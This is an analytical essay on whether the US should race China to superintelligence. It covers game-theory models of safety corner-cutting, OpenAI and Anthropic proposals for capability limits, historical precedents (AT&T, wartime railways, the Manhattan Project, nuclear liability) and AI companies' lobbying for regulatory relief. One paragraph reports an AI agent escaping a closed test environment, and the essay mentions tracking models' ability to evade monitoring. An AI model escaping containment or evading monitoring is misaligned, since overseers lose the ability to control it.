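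Some acceleration has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that automate more and more of their own development. How much faster this makes progress is hard for outsiders to establish. The evaluation organisation METR examined the question with unusual access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore cannot check the premise on which the race argument most depends.

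Sceptics doubt that even a large lead in software would give a country control over others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that benefit most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity are those that adopt them most widely, which are not always the ones that invent them. He argues that America overtook Britain in the second industrial revolution largely because it spread engineering skills widely. On this view, China's adoption targets are a sensible strategy, and the United States could reach AGI first and still lose the longer contest. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that AI could do the work of the engineers who were once in short supply, though factories and armies would still need time to adapt.

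Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or Stalin's blockade of Berlin. The case isn't conclusive, because the United States had few bombs at first and did not want another war. But a state that wanted to dominate China or Russia today would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at once, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might make this possible through better sensors and missile defences. If so, the rival would have a strong reason to act while its weapons still worked.

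Theft and imitation also shorten leads. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. Rivals can copy a model faster than they can copy a bomb, but a nine-month-old copy would be a poor substitute for the latest model if capability were doubling every month.

A decisive advantage therefore requires AI research to accelerate sharply, the results to become usable weapons quickly, those weapons to defeat nuclear deterrence, and the secrets to be kept long enough. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give a decisive advantage a 24 per cent chance. That is high enough to worry about, but far from the certainty with which politicians speak of winning. RAND, a research institute close to the US defence establishment, treats the matter as uncertain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises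 its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which would spend money now on safety, monitoring, and crisis plans so that the government could still choose later. A country following it would avoid any exemption or takeover that it could not easily reverse.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Critics of race talk worry about its effects, whether or not it is accurate. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separated the dangers of the rhetoric from those of an actual race. Talk of a race can make people treat safety work as a delay and foreign researchers as enemies, even if nobody is racing yet. A real race adds the temptation to cut corners and a greater risk of conflict, and victory could give the winner too much power. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was pursuing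 a decisive superintelligence, and that American belief in such an effort could provoke one.

An obvious objection is that not talking about a race won't stop one that already exists. This is a fair objection to the 2018 paper, which mostly warned about the future, but a weaker one to the 2025 paper, which disputes whether the race exists. The Chinese companies' remarks on self-improvement have since strengthened the case that it does, but they show what the companies want, not what the state has ordered.

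*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argues that these are reasons not to race. It describes three risks that grow with the size of the advantage. A rival that saw itself about to lose permanently would have reason to attack first. A system able to overpower a great power could also overpower its makers if they failed to control it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how. A government or company that did control such a system might escape every domestic check.

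They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The following invented scores show how well the United States would do in each case. China's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

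| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Anything that makes Chinese restraint easier to verify may raise *p* above that level, while speeches about winning lower it. If racing while China held back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

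The question then is whether a state would be better off racing alone than if both sides held back. Katzke and Futerman think it wouldn't, because racing risks war and loss of control. People who expect to control superintelligence, and who doubt that China would start a war to stop it, can consistently rate racing alone as better. They can also object that verification is the difficult part of mutual restraint, since a government might hide a small research team even if it couldn't hide a large data centre. But they can't consistently warn that superintelligence could destroy a nuclear-armed state while treating the dangers of building it in a hurry as minor.

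In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats more than trust. They argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect to achieve dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the great powers are already in this position. They would stabilise it by making clear which projects would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and might attack it. They still want the United States to compete in other ways, for example by making more chips at home, and want to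 keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak partly because an intelligence explosion, unlike a missile launch, may look from outside like normal activity at a data centre. A government might therefore strike too early or discover the danger too late. Sabotage might also only delay a project if its researchers and backups survived, and bombing the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Defenders of the comparison can reply that a government may hold back even if it thinks sabotage is likely rather than certain. But if threats of sabotage do work, a country gains little by exempting or nationalising its developers so that they can move faster, since its rivals would try to stop them either way.

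### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published in 2013, models the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

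A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone, the leader chooses

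*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so that Δ is 0.3, and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and finishes with 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the other team has no reason to cut that far. If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and it would do so because losing would be worth only 0.35. The leader therefore stops at 0.6 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

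| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Aschenbrenner is right that a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But lower enmity between rivals has the same effect. Race rhetoric raises enmity, and if enmity doubles along with the lead, the danger stays the same.

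In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, two teams that know both capabilities face an average disaster risk of two in three. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk falls to one in two. A team that knows it is only just ahead has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that might be far in front. This result counts against having governments watch each other's progress closely, although they can't verify an agreement without doing so.

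The model assumes that all safety work reduces speed, that the race happens only once, and that the teams cannot make binding agreements. Each assumption makes the result bleaker than it needs to be. Some safety work improves the product, and companies that deal with one another repeatedly can punish cheating.

### Do the developers think they have to race?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed the kind of agreement that the model rules out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, but call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved, and laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026),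 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and reports their argument that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text before it has any further training. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing".

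Kaplan also explained why the measure would fail if laboratories used it alone. It misses what models learn through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same result on the measure but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal test of general capability. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the measure but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first. A company could also make its figure look worse with almost no loss of capability, or shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

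The exchange shows that people who run two leading developers don't think racing is inevitable. They describe something close to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each would slow down if the others did. But a company risks very little by saying so. As Constantin points out, the OpenAI post doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

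OpenAI's conduct in September is better evidence than either essay. The company says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. If that account is right, a leading American developer stopped for a while without waiting for China, or even its American rivals, to do the same.

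## What happened when earlier industries were called vital to national defence?

People on both sides of the AI debate cite earlier industries that Washington treated as too important for ordinary rules. The R Street Institute warns that state control of important technologies, especially communications, has historically reduced competition and innovation. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, draw the opposite lesson from spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Telecommunications fits neither argument well, because its most famous American laboratory, Bell Labs, belonged to a private monopoly that the Defense Department spent three decades protecting.

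### AT&T and the antitrust suits

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T dominated long-distance calls, owned most local telephone companies and bought its equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. In January 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help. The company was building missiles, managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory and about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the defendant was in fact Western Electric). Charles E. Wilson, the defense secretary, then sent the attorney general a letter, written by AT&T, arguing that the separation would damage critical defence projects and "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

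The Justice Department gave up on the separation in January 1956, when it settled the case with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides agree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license its patents and stay out of every business except regulated communications and work for the government. The Defense Department's letter was one reason for the settlement. The Eisenhower administration was also friendlier to big business than Truman's had been, and the telephone regulator had advised that a break-up was unnecessary.

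Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared inventions that built on Bell patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. They found that the patent terms, which gave free access to the Bell patents, led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A likely explanation is that AT&T still controlled the telephone market, so newcomers had few possible customers there.

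The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* blames the 1956 decree on "a loss of nerve" under pressure from AT&T. The committee was not neutral, since it was promoting a bill to restrain AT&T's former subsidiaries. But suspicion about the decree had already helped produce the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires a judge to check that an antitrust settlement serves the public interest.

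The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Defense Department objected again. In February 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that control of American strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. He later told the Senate that he wanted the suit dismissed. William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that he did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away". A Defense Department paper followed in June, predicting that a break-up would have "a lethal long-term effect" on the network. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) describes both the exchange and the paper.

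AT&T submitted the Defense Department's paper as evidence, and the judge held a hearing on its origins. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.*, found that the department had taken the technical parts almost entirely from AT&T. Nobody in the responsible agency seemed able to check them, and the only official who claimed the necessary expertise was a lawyer. AT&T was the only company given a chance to comment on the draft, and officials had not approached any telecommunications company that favoured a break-up. Greene still admitted the paper, because the department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it anyway, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study.

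A task force from several cabinet departments asked President Reagan to drop the antitrust case against AT&T, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, but the decision was left to Baxter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. The Defense Department won a small concession that required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Bolling, an Army colonel, worried about losing a single company that could keep the whole network running, but thought the armed forces could also benefit from competition.

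The predicted lethal effect did not occur, and the government and the telephone companies set up a joint centre to coordinate service in emergencies. This outcome does not disprove Wilson's earlier claim, because AT&T kept Western Electric in 1984. But in 1996, three years after it stopped managing Sandia, AT&T spun off most of that business for commercial reasons. The Pentagon had called such a separation contrary to the nation's vital interests, but it went ahead without a national emergency.

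Officials who assess AI developers face the problem Greene identified, because the developers know far more than the government about their unreleased models. If a defence department endorses a company's claim that a rule would make the country lose its lead, the endorsement adds little unless the department's own engineers have checked the figures. It is harder for an AI developer than it was for AT&T to claim to be irreplaceable, because AT&T ran the only complete national network, whereas the United States has several frontier developers.

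### Railways and wires in the First World War

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railway companies tried to coordinate traffic themselves through a Railroads' War Board, as EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* explains. But by winter they still could not load and ship all the material the war required. On 26 December, President Woodrow Wilson announced a federal takeover and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. McAdoo's new agency directed about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. Shareholders kept their shares, so the government controlled the railways without owning them.

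In March 1918, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) set the terms for government control of the railways. The government could pay each company up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. It kept any surplus and covered any deficit, with an initial $500 million from Congress. It had to return the railways in substantially the same repair as it had found them, no more than 21 months after the formal end of the war. Congress also declared the law an emergency measure that set no precedent for public ownership.

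While the federal government controlled the railways, people could still sue them, and a railway could not defend itself by claiming to be an arm of the government. Antitrust cases continued, although a court could delay enforcing its judgment if the government asked. But the states lost much of their power over prices. In June 1919, the Supreme Court upheld federal railway and telephone rates against states that objected. The companies escaped some state regulation because the federal government had taken control of them, but AI companies have asked for similar relief while remaining independent.

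McAdoo combined competing services and ordered more than 100,000 standardised railway cars. Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of federal control "reasonably successful" but controversial. Federal control also cost the Treasury roughly a billion dollars, as wages and prices rose faster than the government raised its charges. It is hard to say how much of this loss came from bad management, because private operators would have faced the same inflation.

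After the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of control because he thought private owners would not make the huge investments the railways needed (Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* reproduces his case). Railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Wilson returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, and Congress guaranteed the companies' income for another six months. In the Second World War, the government left the railways under private control except for about three weeks in the winter of 1943–44, when President Roosevelt took them over to prevent a strike.

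The Post Office ran the telephone system from 1 August 1918 to 1 August 1919, and also took over the telegraph. Only about three months of that period came before the armistice. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was already pressing for federal ownership of interstate communications in 1913, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, so the war gave him a chance to try a policy he had wanted for other reasons. AT&T benefited because the government guaranteed its interest and dividend payments and Burleson raised long-distance rates by about 20 per cent.

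The railways are a good precedent for one part of the case for state control. Competently run companies could not produce the result the country needed, even with a voluntary board, much as Aschenbrenner expects competing AI companies to neglect security. But the 1918 compensation terms, which were based on average income over three years, would be hard to apply to an AI developer. A developer that lost $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion in the three years before a takeover would have an average income of minus $4 billion, although investors might value it at hundreds of billions. Most AI companies would probably have to be paid under the 1918 law's exception for companies in abnormal conditions, which allowed the president to agree whatever payment he found just.

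Returning the property would be just as difficult. A railway is still useful after 26 months if somebody maintains the track, but Schneier and Sanders point out that an AI model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. A government that returned a model two years later would be handing back something worth very little, and the researchers who could build its successor might have left.

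### The Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The government owned the main plants and paid companies to run them. DuPont, which built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave up any patents, but insisted that the government cover its liabilities.

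The Army had no existing atomic bomb industry to buy out. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares publicly, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Buying one of them at that price would cost nearly thirty times as much as the Manhattan Project. Schneier and Sanders avoid this difficulty by having the government wait until the market has rejected the companies. Their plan could work if the aim is to preserve a public service, but a government that believed it was in a race would struggle to wait for a stock-market crash.

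The bomb also had a single customer, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed plainly that it worked. AI developers sell the same models to programmers, hospitals and banks, and the income helps pay for research. A secret government project would have to replace that money, and would lose much of what developers learn from seeing customers use their models. If the project kept selling the models, it would have to give up much of its secrecy.

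The Manhattan Project was hidden more effectively from Congress than from the Soviet Union. Most workers did not know what they were making, and only a few members of Congress knew what they were funding. As a senator, Harry Truman dropped an inquiry into Hanford at the war secretary's request. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, 13 days after he became president. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting from inside the project for more than a year. Aschenbrenner wants Congress and the courts to restrain a government AGI project, but they did little to restrain the Manhattan Project.

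The Manhattan Project also outlasted the race that had started it. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The war against Japan gave the government another reason to continue, and it had already built the factories.

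### Atomic energy after the war

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Only the commission could own plutonium, enriched uranium or the plants that produced them in quantity. Congress also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which covered most information about designing nuclear weapons and producing or using their materials. The restrictions applied even to private discoveries, so a physicist's new idea could be secret as soon as he had it. Congress set death as the maximum penalty for passing such data to a foreign power with intent to harm the United States.

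The US government's monopoly on reactors lasted from 1946 to 1954. American officials worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, which were also developing nuclear power. A small Soviet station at Obninsk began supplying electricity in June 1954. That August, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Competition with foreign rivals helped to justify both creating the monopoly and ending it.

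Manufacturers and power companies did not want to risk ruin from a single nuclear accident, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In March 1957, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed later that year, provided up to $500 million of government cover on top of private insurance and limited total liability to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Victims would have had to bear the rest or ask Congress for help.

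After a period of government monopoly, the nuclear industry received a limit on its liability but remained under strict federal control. Courts later held that federal law preempted states' own radiation safety rules for reactors. In return, every reactor needed a federal licence. OpenAI's 2025 proposal sought similar relief from liability and state rules, but offered only a voluntary partnership with the government in exchange.

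Congress later shifted most of the cost of Price-Anderson from taxpayers to the industry. If the damage from an accident exceeds one reactor's insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to insurance payments of about $71 million, well below the limit. A similar pool would be less reliable for AI, because only a few frontier developers could share a loss and one flaw might affect several of their models at once.

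State control would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear materials. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and inspectors can count them. Advanced chips share some of these properties, but model weights do not.

### Who decided when the measures ended?

| Measure | Years in force | Who ended it, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Federal control of railways | 1917–1920 | President and Congress |
| Federal control of telephones | 1918–1919 | Congress |
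| Settlement that kept AT&T whole | 1956–1984 | Justice Department and AT&T, with a judge's approval |
| State monopoly on reactors | 1946–1954 | Congress |
| Restricted data | 1946 to the present | Congress; officials can release particular secrets |
| Limit on nuclear liability | 1957 to the present | Congress |

The wartime takeovers were the shortest measures, partly because Congress had planned for the railways' return and their owners wanted them back. But the 21-month time limit for the railways would begin only when the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty, and the Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles. Wilson had to use a separate power that let him return the railways whenever he thought it desirable. The agency that had run them then spent years settling accounts and closed in July 1939, according to the National Archives'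 *Guide to Federal Records*.

A company that benefits from an exemption has little reason to want it to end. Congress originally passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years, to help a new industry get started. It has renewed the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and the current term runs to the end of 2065, 108 years after the first reactors received the protection. Secrecy is also hard to end, because outsiders can't easily show that a secret has become harmless if they don't know what it is.

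The officials in charge of a measure were often reluctant to give it up. McAdoo wanted five more years, and the Defense Department was still defending AT&T's structure 25 years after the 1956 settlement. The pressure to stop usually came from people with other responsibilities, such as Baxter. Courts can also intervene. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills after less than two months.

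An AGI race would be harder to declare over than a war, because it may have no armistice and there is no agreed test for AGI. If Congress granted an exemption or a power of control until the race was won, the people who benefited could always say that it was still going on. A fixed expiry date would force them to make their case again, though Congress might simply agree with them, as it did when it extended Price-Anderson.

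## Which rules have been waived or resisted in the name of AI security?

AI companies got a formal chance to ask for relief from regulation in February 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that officials said the plan would prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hindering private companies. The White House received more than 8,000 responses, according to *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

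### What the companies asked for

Besides relief from state laws, OpenAI wanted exceptions to several federal rules. It suggested a "national security waiver" from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It also suggested temporarily waiving the security approval that cloud software needs before federal agencies can use it. OpenAI said this approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in commercial practice, and that there was no clear evidence it protected government data any better. Under the waiver, suppliers would still have had to accept continuous monitoring. The proposal may have been sensible, but it used a national security argument, competition with China, to justify relaxing a security rule.

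OpenAI also asked for more state direction of other companies. It proposed using the Defense Production Act to put data centres' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other customers' orders, which would have meant a longer wait for a town that needed the same transformer.

In its response to the White House, Google (2025) called for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, so that the country would have a single framework focused on national security. Google also opposed making developers liable when customers misuse their models, and opposed disclosure rules that could give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting round a model's protections. That risk is a good reason to keep the details of a safeguard secret, but a poor reason to hide a serious accident. Google even used the security argument to defend a procedure for challenging wrongly granted patents,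 because foreign owners, some of them Chinese, could use such patents to obstruct American AI.

Meta, which makes models that anyone can download, worried most about limits on releasing them. It told the White House that export controls on such models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Platformer, which obtained the submission from Meta, notes that researchers had already used Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. An open model may well spread American technology among friendly countries, but its developer can't keep it from unfriendly ones. Companies still make the case for open models, and an August 2026 letter on the website of Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership will depend more on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any one frontier model.

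Anthropic (2025) cited the same rivalry to argue for more rules. It wanted the government to test powerful models for dangers to national security, and said that if the evidence showed critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them too. It asked for tighter controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and for a lower limit on how many advanced chips some countries could order without review. The limit was then 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. It did not ask for preemption or for any change to copyright law. The only relief it sought was faster permits for power stations and data centres, because developers who couldn't get electricity at home might move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal.

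Each company's view of national security suited its business. Meta gave models away and wanted no limits on doing so. Google rented out computing power and complained that export rules burdened American cloud companies. Anthropic made no chips, so a ban on selling them to China cost it little. Like AT&T's warnings about a break-up, these claims need support from someone with less at stake.

### Copyrighted training data

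OpenAI argued that training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use", which American law allows in some circumstances without the owner's permission. It wrote that Chinese developers would use the material regardless of the law, and that if American companies alone lost access, "the race for AI is effectively over". Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called data "a national security resource" in a Fox Business interview (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still arguing in August 2026 that American developers were at a disadvantage in training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

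OpenAI is probably right that Chinese developers would not stop. But an American company that lost fair use could still license the data. More than 400 Hollywood figures made this point in their submission, and Platformer calls it absurd to think that paying for data would instantly lose the race. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends on licences being too expensive or too slow to obtain. Google came closer to arguing this when it warned of unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with copyright owners. A developer that needs millions of works, many by people who are hard to trace, would have real difficulty licensing them.

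Even so, a government could solve that difficulty without making the material free. American musicians can record a cover version of a published song without asking the songwriter, provided they pay a set royalty. Congress could create a similar compulsory licence for AI training, which would give developers quick access to the data and authors some money. If the purpose is to keep up with China, developers need that access, whoever pays for it.

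In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. The payment was compensation for piracy, so it is at best a rough guide to what licences would cost, but Anthropic has remained one of the leading developers. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had not shown that training harmed the market for their books. He was unimpressed by warnings that paying authors would stop the technology, and wrote that if companies needed the books as badly as they claimed, they would find a way to pay.

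President Trump has sympathised with AI companies over copyright but has not exempted them from it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not address copyright directly, but when he launched it he suggested that strict enforcement would hold American companies back against China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he said a national framework should ensure respect for copyright. The White House has since said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright, though this does not bind judges. Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* calls the statement a masterpiece of strategic ambiguity. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) found the early rulings favourable to developers, but advised them to be cautious until Congress or the Supreme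 Court settles the question.

### State AI laws

After the House passed its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, Republican senators tied it to federal broadband money, partly because the Senate's rules for budget bills exclude provisions that don't affect the budget. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' rights over their likenesses, then decided that version was too weak and moved to strike the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted with the majority once he had lost. But members of both parties did oppose it, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* notes that some Republican governors objected too. Attempts to attach a moratorium to later bills also failed.

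The administration then tried to use federal funding to discourage state laws. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the July plan proposed adjusting funding to take account of each state's AI rules. Trump went further in his executive order of 11 December (Federal Register, 2025), declaring that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that to win it, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

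Trump made three complaints about state regulation: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate business beyond the state's borders. Only the first has much to do with speed. The only example he named was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

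An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump used it to direct federal officials:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny the states that had them part of the remaining money from the federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
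- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress, without overriding state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The Justice Department's first test came in Colorado, where it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block the discrimination law. According to Addicting Info, the department argued that the law would in effect make companies consider race, sex and religion, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its argument did not involve China. A judge can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but not simply because the law might hinder the country in an AI race.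 Trump's complaint about laws that reach across state borders could be a ground for a lawsuit, though in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pig farming that mostly affected farmers in other states.

No court ruled on Colorado's original law. On 14 May the governor, Jared Polis, signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has helped make an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already delayed its law after complaints from industry. California's law on frontier developers, which is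 much closer than Colorado's to the sort of law OpenAI had wanted to escape, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement, more than three months after the deadline in Trump's order. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as overridden wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, a state can keep enforcing its law and let a court decide who is right.

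In March 2026 the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI and enforce their ordinary laws against everyone.

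In November Trahan proposed a further retreat, to "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, federal law would override a state's 30-day deadline but not a 24-hour one. Developers might still face fifty different laws above the national minimum, the patchwork they had complained about. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as the leading one there. At the end of November 2026, a year after Trump's order, no federal statute overrode state AI laws.

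### Data centres and electricity

Companies did much better with building permits. On 23 July 2025 Trump issued an executive order on data centres, as Cooper, Klapper and colleagues explain in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. He described data centres as part of an industrial effort essential to national security, and told officials to create more "categorical exclusions", which let a type of project skip detailed environmental study. He also told them to look for ways to ease rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and to offer federal land, including sites on military bases.

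The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the power lines, turbines and other equipment that serve them. A project can qualify by protecting national security, but $500 million of committed investment is enough on its own, so a data centre that generates advertising pictures can also qualify. In this respect, the order is broader than the security waiver OpenAI had suggested.

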